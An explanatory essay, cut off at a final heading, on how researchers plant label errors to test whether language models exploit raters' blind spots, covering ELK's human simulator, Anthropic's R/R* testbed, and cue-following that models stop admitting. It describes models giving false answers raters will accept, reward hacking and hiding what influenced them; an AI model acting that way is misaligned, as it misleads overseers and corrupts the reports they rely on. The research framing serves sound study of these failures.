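# Limits of artificially injected label errors as evidence about adversarial misreporting

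## How label errors are planted and what the correlation test measures

AI safety researchers plant label errors to study whether a language model tells the people who train it what it knows or what they will accept. Developers train most language models partly on judgements from a rater, which can be a person or another model standing in for one. The rater marks answers right or wrong or gives them scores, and training shifts the model towards answers that earn good marks. Raters make mistakes, and some of those mistakes follow a pattern. A blind spot is a class of questions on which a rater is predictably wrong, so a model that knows the right answer loses marks by giving it.

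It is hard to catch a model giving in to this pressure, because showing that both the rater and the model are wrong requires the correct answer from some other source. Planting errors avoids this problem because the experimenter starts with questions whose correct answers are known (the ground truth). The experimenter deliberately mislabels a chosen class of these questions, trains a model on the result, and checks where the model's false answers fall. If they are concentrated in the mislabelled class, the model's errors correlate with the rater's. This correlation is easy to measure, but much more evidence is needed to show that it arises because the model has learned where its rater is weak and exploits the weakness.

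### Honest reporters and human simulators

The worry comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its trainers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that operates a vault holding a diamond, which people watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good to them. Some of these sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. Because the system predicted the video correctly even in these cases, its internal computation must somehow represent the swap or tampering.

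To get at this information, the trainers add a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They can train it only on scenes they understand. An honest reporter (originally called the "direct translator") answers from that information. A human simulator predicts what a person looking at the same video and actions would believe, and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers on scenes that people judge correctly, so training does not favor either. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which devised the vault example, describes the case where they differ. In one world the diamond is safe. In another, a thief has taken it and a hacked camera shows it in place, so the video is the same in both. The human simulator answers "Yes" in both worlds, while the honest reporter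 answers "Yes" in the first and "No" in the second.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and the difference appears only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. The paper also distinguishes truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which are the model's own best guess. An answer is a best guess if the model assigns no other answer a higher probability, given what it observes. A model that gives a wrong answer out of ignorance is therefore honest, so a count of false answers can include honest ones.

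Mistakes in the training labels break the tie between the two reporters in favor of the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues observe that the simulator copies the mistakes and fits the labels better, while an honest reporter is penalized for correct answers. Friedl and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If the rater's mistakes during training are learnable, then every "robustly capable" model, meaning one whose answers stay optimal for the training objective however the environment shifts, simulates the rater. Even with flawless labels, a training method that is indifferent between capable models may still produce the simulator if the rater would err somewhere outside the training data. Christiano and colleagues regard this flawless case as the deeper problem and leave label errors mostly to an appendix. Planted-error tests study label errors, which have the advantage that an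 experimenter can introduce them and observe the effects.

Real models fall short of the optimality in the theorem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some of the weaker models' errors but learned others. The extent to which a given model simulates its rater therefore has to be measured.

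A human simulator need not be strategic. In the vault example, the simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video, and training keeps this procedure because its answers match the labels. The procedure doesn't involve choosing between the truth and a falsehood that would go undetected, and it could give the same answer if someone announced that an expert would grade it, or that nobody would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave motives out of the problem. They want answers about the physical world, such as whether the camera shows what is in the room, and make no claim about whether the AI is "lying".

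Adversarial misreporting is a different and stronger claim. Here, a misreport is a false answer from a model that an independent test shows has the knowledge to answer correctly. It is adversarial when the model chooses the false answer strategically, because it expects the rater to accept it, so the answer changes when the expected rater changes. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares such a model to a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher and learns to give answers that earn high grades, knowing that they are flawed. A classmate who had memorised the teacher's faulty answer key would give the same answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between models that learn by imitating people, which may reproduce their errors, and models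 that learn to earn high ratings, which may produce errors that raters cannot detect.

### The steps of the test

The experiment needs questions with known correct answers, which restricts its subject matter. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built twelve datasets of two-answer questions, each with one set of true labels and one set of systematically false ones. They note that experiments are impractical in fields where human experts actually struggle, because there would be no ground truth to measure against, so they rely on subjects such as arithmetic.

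The experimenter then corrupts a class of labels according to a rule. In the addition dataset of Mallen and colleagues, each item shows a sum with a proposed result, and the false labels accept the result only if its first digit is one too high: 23 + 45 = 78 counts as true, and 23 + 45 = 68 as false. Another dataset asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second. There the false labels mark a contradiction whenever the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never". (The purpose was to train models that make one persona's mistakes and answer correctly for another.)

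Researchers plant label errors according to a rule, rather than at random, because a capable model may smooth over scattered errors. Harris and colleagues point to evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions first, and fitting scattered errors would take a complicated function. When the errors are systematic, a simple wrong heuristic accounts for a large share of the labels, so training is likely to find it. Anthropic makes the same point using R\* for the correct reward and R for the reward the model actually gets. The dangerous case is a model that can predict the difference R − R\*, and Anthropic proposes testbeds in which researchers create that difference themselves.

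The experimenter then trains the model, either directly on the corrupted labels, so that it learns to copy the wrong answers, or by letting it produce its own answers and corrupting their scores. Harris and colleagues corrupted the scores in a small experiment on one-digit addition, in which a user proposed an answer and the model said whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while endorsing one earned a "suggestibility" score between 0.5 and 1.5, so endorsing a wrong answer scored higher than rejecting it whenever the suggestibility score was above 1.

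Their figures also show why a planted-error test needs a baseline. The untrained model had a false-positive rate of 47.4%, and models trained on this reward with no description of the rater ended at 47.9%. Without the first figure, an experimenter could wrongly attribute the second to a faulty reward. The baseline can be the same model before training or, better, a copy trained the same way on correct labels.

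A separate check must then establish that the model knows the right answers. Christiano and colleagues set a demanding standard for saying that a model answered badly despite knowing better. The model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong, and it must know that the answer is wrong. This last condition is most plausible when the model correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event but denies that the event happened. In practice, the easiest check is to ask the model the questions before training it on any corrupted labels, though later training may overwrite what it knew.

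A more direct check uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates whether a statement is true. Mallen and colleagues trained probes in contexts where the model answered correctly and tested them in contexts where it had learned to answer falsely. In the training contexts, the truth and the answer the model was about to give were the same, so a probe might have learned to detect either one. Testing it where the two differ shows which it learned. The probes were scored by how reliably they ranked true items above false ones. The best kind recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. The correct answer was therefore still largely present in models whose output contradicted it.

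The labels are in doubt in these experiments, so a method that needs none has some appeal. Burns and colleagues search for a direction in the activations that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as the probabilities of their being true should. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while their method's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is encouraging, but they also report that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

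Finally, the experimenter counts false reports inside and outside the corrupted class. This count should use new questions, because a model could produce the whole effect on training questions by repeating memorised labels.

### A worked table

Suppose the questions ask whether short computer programs work. The rater passes every program that fails only when its input is empty, because the experimenter has written that error into the labels. Of 1,000 new programs, 200 fail only in this way, so the rater is wrong about 200 and right about 800. Suppose also, for now, that the knowledge check finds that the model knows all 1,000 answers. The model misreports 120 of the 200 and 40 of the other 800.

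| | Model reports falsely | Model reports correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Rater right | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The model's rate of false reports is 60% (120/200) inside the corrupted class and 5% (40/800) outside it. An honest reporter with the same knowledge would have a rate of 0% in both places, while a perfect simulator of the rater would have 100% inside and 0% outside. Inside the class, the model is closer to the simulator than to the honest reporter, but its false reports outside the class are unrelated to the rater's errors. The 60% is informative only in comparison with the 5%, because a model that reported falsely 60% of the time everywhere would have the same rate inside the class. If the 160 false reports had been spread without regard to class, about 32 of them would have fallen inside it, rather than 120.

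A single number for the association is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. Write a and b for the counts in the top row of the table and c and d for those in the row below. Then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

and here

φ = (120 × 760 − 80 × 40) / √(200 × 800 × 160 × 840) ≈ 0.60.

Phi is one way to express the blind-spot correlation, the degree to which a model's misreports fall on its rater's errors. A phi of 0 means no association, and 1 means the model reports falsely on exactly the questions the rater gets wrong.

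With these totals, the phi coefficient could not have reached 1, because there were only 160 false reports and 200 errors; its maximum is about 0.87. Phi also depends on the size of the corrupted class. If the rates stay at 60% and 5% but the rater is wrong on only 20 of 1,000 questions, phi drops to about 0.32, although the model treats each kind of question as before. Comparisons between experiments should therefore use the pair of rates as well as phi. Phi also gives no information about causes, since it stays the same if the rater and the model are swapped in the table.

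The knowledge check can greatly change the result. Programs that fail only on empty input are easy to misjudge, and the model may miss the fault for the same reason a person would. Suppose the check shows that the model doesn't know the answer for 110 of the 200 programs in the corrupted class and 30 of the 800 outside it, and that its reports on all 140 are false. Those 140 reports are honest mistakes. Excluding them leaves 10 misreports among the 90 questions in the class that the model can answer (11%) and 10 among the 770 outside it (1.3%), and phi falls from 0.60 to 0.20. Most of the original correlation came from a difficulty the model shared with its rater, and would have appeared even in a model with no tendency to misreport. The check can also be wrong. If a probe wrongly indicates that the model knows an answer, an honest mistake is counted as misreporting.

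### From correlation to exploitation

The argument starts from a table like the first one above, with the knowledge check passed. The first inference is that the model exploits its raters, because its misreports fall where its rater is wrong. The second is that models that learn from real raters will do the same, including on questions where it would matter most. The argument depends on three assumptions: resemblance, mechanism and checkability.

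Resemblance is the assumption that planted errors are similar enough to natural errors, which raters make unprompted, for a model to respond to both in the same way. The rule about empty input is clear and has no exceptions, but a tired engineer misses that fault only on some days. Her misses probably depend on the program's length and on how confident the accompanying explanation sounds.

The mechanism assumption is that strategic exploitation produced the correlation. Imitation could also have produced it, if the model repeats the rater's errors because they were in the training labels, without estimating what the rater will accept. A model that had only learned the rule "programs that fail only on empty input count as working" would fill in the table the same way. It would also pass the knowledge check if it still represented internally which programs actually fail.

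Every question in the table has a known answer, so the experiment can examine only blind spots where the rater is wrong and the experimenter knows the right answer. In the vault, nobody outside the system knows whether the diamond is there. Applying the table's results to the vault requires assuming that a model behaves the same way on questions nobody can check as it does on questions somebody can.

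## The case for planting errors

Researchers plant errors, knowing the result is artificial, because they can rarely work out how natural errors affected a model. Natural errors aren't marked, so someone has to find them, and nobody knows how many were missed. Raters also tend to err on hard questions, where a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the label errors.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied natural errors, which took a lot of work. The errors came from a test suite that developers use to reward models for solving short programming tasks. It has about three tests per task, so some wrong programs pass. To find them, Zhang needed a second suite with about 105 tests per task, a statistical control for difficulty, and an audit of all 2,821 cases in which the first suite rewarded a program that the second rejected. The audit confirmed faulty code in only about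 48% of these cases. A researcher who used the second suite as an answer key could have counted about twice as many errors as there were.

### Location, dose and a control group

An experimenter who plants errors knows where each one is and decides how many there are. If a control copy of the model trains on the same questions with correct labels, any difference in behaviour larger than the usual variation between training runs must come from the planted errors.

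Write p₁ for the rate of false reports in the model trained on corrupted labels and p₀ for the rate in the control copy. The effect of the errors is then

effect = (p₁ − p₀) inside the corrupted class − (p₁ − p₀) outside it.

Subtracting the control copy's rate of false reports from the model's rate on the corrupted class removes false reports that would have occurred anyway because the class is hard. Subtracting the same difference for the other programs removes any general damage that bad labels did to the model. Suppose a model reports falsely on 60% of the programs in the corrupted class and 5% of the others, while its control copy does so on 50% and 4%. The effect is 10 − 1 = 9 percentage points, far less than the 55-point gap between the model's own two rates.

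Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, applied this reasoning to a naturally occurring blind spot. They trained two models to answer trivia questions or reply "I don't know". The rater was another language model, called the judge. An answer earned 1 point if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. After training with one strict judge, Llama-3.1-8B refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, such as Rome for the Roman Empire, on questions that never appeared in training. It still named the capitals of present-day states. Its training questions had included twelve about former states that it answered correctly, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers.

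This was suggestive, but a strict judge rejects many answers of every kind, and a model trained to be cautious may simply drop the answers it is least sure of. Yue and Vance therefore replaced the judge with a fixed list of another judge's verdicts on the 750 training questions, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals refused by Llama | Refused by Qwen |
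|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The top row is the control, which shows how much refusal came from the judge's general strictness rather than from the twelve verdicts. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and these could differ widely. The two Llama runs in the top row had refusal rates of 9% and 54%. Even so, for both models, every run with all twelve answers rejected had more refusals than every run with none rejected. When Yue and Vance made the same change to a more lenient list, Llama's refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

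They also blocked the words "I don't know" to check what the models knew. Models trained by strict judges then named the right capital for at least 90% of the former states they had refused. The misreport here is a false claim of ignorance, and the experiment doesn't test whether the model directed it at the judge. But the experiment leaves little doubt that the twelve verdicts caused the misreport, which studying only the judge's natural errors could not have established.

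Planting errors also lets an experimenter change the kind of error while keeping the task the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and compared training with an exact checker to training with versions of it made faulty in several ways. Moderate random faults slowed learning but hardly changed final performance. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format also only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid that format.

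Faults that rewarded wrong answers did more harm. In one version the checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", and in another any output containing "python". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, reports accuracies of 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Although the two faults look alike, models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while those rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code and made up its output.

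Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A\*(y), summed over the outputs y in Sₜ.

Here Sₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A\*(y) is how many standard deviations an output's true reward lies above or below the average for the same question. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than average. Among triggers that were common before training, those with a positive C(t) tended to make learning stall below its usual level, while those with a negative C(t) made it collapse.

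The error rate did not predict the damage well. In one version, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. When the researchers allowed wrong answers on only one side, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the literature that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. This would have been hard to show as clearly with natural errors, because their structure and rate usually vary together.

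### The R and R\* testbed

In 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science team recommended a general recipe for such experiments. It has four steps:

1. Take a true reward R\* and introduce systematic errors to get a corrupted reward R.
2. Make sure that the model understands the errors, for example through a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that explains some of them.
3. Train the model on R, possibly with a technique meant to improve oversight.
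4. Evaluate the model on R\*.

Much of the recipe's value depends on the second step. The difference R − R\* is zero wherever the rater is right. Suppose the rater wrongly passes every program that fails only on empty input. A model that approves such a program gets R = 1 when it deserves R\* = 0, so the difference is +1. A model that correctly rejects it gets R = 0 when it deserves 1, so the difference is −1. Anyone who can predict these differences knows where the rater will reward a false answer over a true one.

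Anthropic's team grants that the difference sometimes won't matter for training. It becomes dangerous once a model can predict human error. Today's models may not be able to predict their raters' errors, but later ones may, so the second step supplies that ability artificially.

Without that step, a good result would be hard to interpret. A model trained on R that still did well on R\* might have detected the errors and not exploited them, or it might never have detected them. In the addition experiment by Harris and colleagues, for example, models with no description of their rater had a steady false-positive rate. That is little evidence of how they would have behaved with information about when endorsing a wrong answer would be rewarded. The easiest way to provide this information is in a system prompt. It can also be trained into the model, as when researchers taught a model 52 invented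 errors of reward models.

The team proposed the recipe as a way to develop better oversight, not as a test of whether models deceive. They want techniques that use the model itself to build a new reward R′ that is closer to R\* than R is. The third step applies a candidate technique, such as adding a debate between AI systems to the reward or training only on cases where the experimenters are confident that R is right. The fourth step measures how much of the true performance the technique recovers. This testbed needs a model that would exploit the errors if nothing stopped it, and the first two steps are meant to produce one. Finding that the model does exploit them confirms that the testbed works, but it is weak evidence about how often models do so in ordinary training.

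Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran an experiment that follows the recipe closely. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers and added a cue to 90% of them, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer, and training rewarded the model for giving that answer. On the other 10%, training rewarded correct answers. This meets the second step without a system prompt, since anyone who reads the cue and learns what it means can predict the error.

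The researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One went straight into training on the corrupted reward. Another first learned to ignore cues. The third first learned to admit in its written reasoning when a cue had influenced it, a treatment the authors call verbalization fine-tuning. All three ended up following the cues more than 99% of the time. This is unsurprising, because the reward left hardly any other way to score well. The more useful measure was the share of all answers that followed a cue without admitting it, on kinds of cue that the preparatory training had not covered:

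| Preparation | Unadmitted cue-following before training on R | After training on R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% |
| Learning to ignore cues | 2.5% | 99% |
| Learning to admit cues | 6% | 6% |

Before training on the corrupted reward, teaching the model to ignore cues looked like the best remedy. Afterwards it was the worst, because the model had learned to follow cues again and had almost stopped admitting them. Skipping the third step of the recipe would have led to the wrong choice of method. However, the experiment checked the model's knowledge only loosely. The model answered about 73% of the questions correctly when they had no cue, so some of its false answers were to questions it would have got wrong anyway.

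### Christiano's held-out category

An experimenter can also withhold part of the supervision instead of corrupting it. In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Paul Christiano (2021) proposed withholding it for a category of questions that experimenters can check but pretend they can't. He wanted to know whether a model that learns to answer honestly where people can check will also answer honestly where they can't.

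Christiano's example is a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Christiano divides the relevant knowledge into grammar, the literal meaning of words, and tone. The trainers can look up grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but the experiment treats them as unable to judge tone. They train the model to answer questions about grammar and definitions accurately, then ask it whether a French speaker sounds angry or sad. The model must have learned something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers, who took no part in this stage of the training, can then check whether the model reports what it has learned.

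Christiano doubted that accurate answers in two categories would be enough to produce accurate answers in the third. He thought success much more likely if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" is no answer to the question of whether the author is angry or sad. The same person can recognise an answer of the right sort, such as one that points to a word suggesting sadness, without knowing whether it is true. The full design looks like this:

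| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Model gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Model gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | Unknown |

Training for plausibility rules out models that give nonsensical answers about tone. The remaining models give either true answers or false ones that sound plausible. Since training has already required them to give true answers about grammar and definitions, Christiano hoped that giving true answers everywhere might be the easiest behavior to learn. Trainers could make plausible false answers harder to produce by adding consistency checks, such as asking about the same construction in several contexts.

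This design also has a control group. Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so comparing results across the two categories could mislead. Christiano therefore suggests testing a single category, such as grammar, in two models, only one of which received supervision on it. The difference between their results is the effect of withholding that supervision.

Planted errors penalise true answers in the corrupted class. Christiano's design instead rewards a true answer about tone and a convincing false one equally, and the experiment shows which the model gives. A model that gives the false answer without being rewarded more for it would be more worrying than one that does so because false answers are rewarded, though this could also come from an ordinary failure to generalise.

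Christiano had in mind a failure he calls the "instrumental policy", in which a capable system learns to tell people what they want to hear instead of being honest. This is close to strategic exploitation, since what people want to hear depends on who is listening. He expected it to become a severe problem eventually but did not expect to see it in models like GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. He meant his experiments to narrow down the reasons for worry. If current models generalised well, the instrumental policy would become the main reason for pessimism about honesty in later ones, while if they generalised badly, researchers would have more mundane problems to study immediately. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. Either way, he expected to learn how best to combine some known answers with checks on plausibility.

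He also thought the instrumental policy was easier to study than deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model can develop a motive to please its raters without planning far ahead or understanding how training works, so he expected simple forms of the instrumental policy to appear much earlier.

Christiano raises two concerns about the analogy between tone and questions that nobody can check. One is that a language model's training text already contains honest answers to questions about French, and few examples of people bluffing convincingly about it. Honesty may therefore be easier to get from the model here than on questions where no human knows the answer. He suggests repeating the experiment with a system that plays a game such as StarCraft but was trained on no text about it, and asking the system to explain what is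 happening in the game.

The other concern, which worried him less, is that the line between tone and grammar may be nothing like the line between what people can and cannot answer. Researchers could test many different divisions to learn when honesty carries over, then ask whether questions beyond human ability differ in any of the ways that matter. Sceptics could also start with divisions closer to the real one, such as training on sentences at school reading levels and testing on college-level ones. He used only three to five categories because he thought the real problem would involve only a few large jumps, from questions people answer quickly to questions they never get right.

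### Showing that a failure is possible and comparing remedies

The strongest case for planting errors is that a controlled experiment can show that a failure is possible, which takes only one clear example. Yue and Vance changed twelve verdicts among 750 questions, and this led a model to withhold most of what it knew in one category. Before their experiment, one could reasonably have doubted that so few errors would have that effect.

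Such experiments can also compare remedies, because every remedy faces the same errors and the experimenter knows the right answers. Yue and Vance tried replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five, but this barely helped because the judges shared the same doubt about former states. The trained models still refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. Refusals fell to 9% and 11% with a simpler method, which sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and, where at least 20 agreed, rewarded that answer. Egashira and colleagues tested occasional use of the exact checker. Using it once every ten steps largely fixed the stalled runs, but the collapsing runs needed it every second step.

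Planting faults can show that some remedies work less well than they first appear to. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that trains a model on labels it generates itself, with no human labels. On one task where models far outperform people, the paper reports 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, against about 60% for human annotators. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, suspected that the usual test questions made methods of this kind look too good. They took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and attached a misleading feature to one of the two at random, such as a note that some character agreed with it. They also built training sets with very few wrong answers, and sets that included political questions with no objective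 answer. None of the methods they tried worked reliably under any of these conditions, and combining methods helped only in part.

Planted errors also allow comparisons across model sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) simulated raters who usually preferred an undetected lie to the truth. They found that a lie detector that sent suspicious answers to better raters worked better in larger models. When the detector caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

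A ranking of remedies holds only for the kinds of error used to test them. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, although a remedy can protect training from one kind and fail against another.

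## The case against drawing conclusions from planted errors

Sceptics doubt the rankings of remedies, and they also doubt that a model's response to designed errors is good evidence of its response to errors nobody designed. In a 2024 dispute, for example, both sides cited the same experiment with planted errors and drew opposite conclusions from it.

### One experiment, two readings

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published a list of reasons he expects sufficiently advanced systems to kill everyone. One was that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns from their feedback learns a distorted version of what they want. He attributed this to the raters rather than to any weakness in the learner. The best way to predict raters' answers is to predict their mistakes too, so a better learner would reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

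In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue by Zack Davis (2024) on the forum LessWrong, an optimistic character objects to this argument. She points out that neural networks can learn well from data in which most of the labels are wrong. If that holds for future systems, biased ratings should make them slightly worse at their work, not deadly.

Her evidence came from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), an image-classification study. For each correctly labelled image, the researchers added copies of images from the same collection with labels picked at random. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one network classified 91% of test digits correctly after training on 100 random labels for each correct one. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels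 for each correct one.

These results are less strange than they sound, because a random label is sometimes right. If 100 random labels are added to one correct label for an image of a digit, about 10 of the random ones will also be correct. About 11 of the 101 labels are then correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appears about 10 times. The correct label is still the most common, although 89% of the labels are wrong. Davis originally had his character speak of twenty wrong labels for every correct one, but later noticed that this was impossible, because nine wrong labels that are each rarer than the correct one can't together outnumber it by more than 9 to 1.

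Rolnick and colleagues suggest a reason why the networks coped. Training adjusts a network by averaging the corrections from a batch of examples. Random labels pull in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the correct labels all pull the same way. For an infinitely large batch, the average penalty that training tries to reduce is

H = −[1/(1 + α)] log ŷ(true) − [α/(m(1 + α))] Σ log ŷ(k), summed over all m classes.

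Here ŷ(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term is smallest when the network is certain of the true class. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability, so this term favors no wrong answer over another. Adding random labels therefore weakens the pull towards the true class but doesn't redirect it towards a wrong one.

The researchers also tried biased errors, since they didn't expect the errors in real datasets to be uniform. They used 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made some wrong labels more common than others, until the most common wrong label was as common as the correct one. This wrong label was the digit that networks most often confused with the correct one in one version, the digit they least often confused with it in another, and a random digit in a third. The choice of digit made little difference, and accuracy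 stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, cited these findings against Yudkowsky in the comments on the dialogue. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had taken over arguing the pessimist's side there and thought the same graphs supported Yudkowsky. He noted that accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50% when the two labels became equally common. The correct label was always at least as common as any other, so the study never tested a class of questions that raters usually get wrong.

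### Relabelling 1s as 7s

To illustrate Wentworth's argument, suppose an experimenter randomly relabels some of the 1s in a training set as 7s and leaves all other labels unchanged. A well-trained network learns how often each label goes with each kind of image. If 20% of the 1s are labeled "7", it will give a new 1 about an 80% probability of being "1" and 20% of being "7". Researchers usually take the most probable label as the network's answer, but they could instead sample an answer according to these probabilities.

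| Share of 1s relabelled as 7 | Most probable label for a 1 | Accuracy on 1s | Accuracy on 1s if the network samples its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | Tie | About 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 7 | 0% | 40% |

At an error rate of 20%, the network's answers contain none of the experimenter's errors. At 50%, chance variation in training determines each answer. At 60%, the network labels every 1 as a 7, even though 40% of its training labels were correct. An experimenter who tested only rates below 50% would conclude that networks don't reproduce their raters' mistakes, while one who tested only rates above 50% would conclude that they do.

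Overall accuracy can hide this failure. If 1s make up a tenth of the digits, relabelling 60% of them corrupts only 6% of all labels. The network then gets every 1 wrong and every other digit right, and its overall accuracy is therefore 90%. The MNIST network trained on labels that were 89% wrong had about the same accuracy, so a few errors concentrated in one class can lower accuracy as much as many scattered ones.

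Priebe and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, found that certain networks tolerate random errors up to the theoretical limit, as long as the errors are symmetric, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. Symmetric errors leave the labels informative until the correct label is no more common than each wrong one. This result doesn't apply to a rater who usually calls a 1 a 7, because those errors all go one way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, warn that someone who deliberately corrupts labels can make a classifier predict wrong labels with high confidence.

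Turner replied that "mislabels 1s often, but less than half the time" was also a compact description of an error, so Yudkowsky's argument should predict that accuracy falls noticeably as such errors become more common. It barely fell. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's wording, which covers predictable errors of any frequency, but the underlying argument requires only that raters are usually wrong on some classes of question.

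Turner also pointed out that a network's outputs have no meaning beyond the names people give them. If most 1s are labeled "7", a network that outputs "7" for a 1 has learned the labels correctly, and no training method could avoid this. That is true, but it doesn't help trainers who wanted to know which digit was in the picture.

### Errors that follow a pattern

The study also left out errors that depend on the particular image, as real mistakes can. Rolnick and colleagues let the wrong labels depend on an image's class but not on the image itself, so every 1 had the same chance of a wrong label, however it was written. Suppose instead that a rater labels 20% of the 1s as 7s, and these are exactly the ones with a long stroke at the top. Most 1s still have the correct label, but none of those with long strokes do, so a network that can detect the stroke will learn to call them 7s.

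One commenter on the dialogue illustrated this point with two decks of cards. Deck A originally contains only 0s and deck B only 1s. Someone swaps cards between them until a third of deck A consists of 1s, and a learner must predict each card. If the swapped cards fall at random, the learner does best by always predicting 0 for deck A, and it will be right every time when tested on the original deck. Now change the commenter's example slightly so that every third card is a 1. The error rate is the same, but the learner will pick up the pattern and predict 0, 0, 1, so it will be wrong a third of the time on the original deck.

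The rule about programs that fail only on empty input makes every label in that class wrong. Good results with scattered errors therefore don't show that a model will resist a systematic error like this one.

### The early fall in accuracy

On Wentworth's account, a network simply outputs the most common label, so accuracy should stay flat until a wrong label becomes more common than the correct one. A commenter in the thread objected that the measured accuracy fell much sooner.

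The objection is right about the measurements. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, adding five random labels for each correct one leaves the correct label on about 17% of the copies of an image and each wrong label on less than 0.1%, so the correct label is about 200 times as common as any wrong one. Accuracy still fell as noise increased, until the network's five best guesses included the correct class only about 70% of the time. On MNIST, the simplest network in the study fell to 40% accuracy with 100 random labels for each correct one, although the correct label was the most common throughout.

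Another commenter suggested that the networks had too little data to learn to ignore the noise, and the study supports this explanation. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Larger batches also helped. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch for a small network on MNIST, its accuracy no longer fell as noise increased. Wentworth's account seems to describe what networks approach with enough data, but the early fall in accuracy shows that a real training run can end up far short of that.

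More data and larger batches help by averaging out random errors, so they don't protect against systematic ones. If 60% of the 1s are labeled "7", the average correction pushes the network towards "7", and every additional batch trains it to make that mistake more consistently.

### Experiments that measure their own set-up

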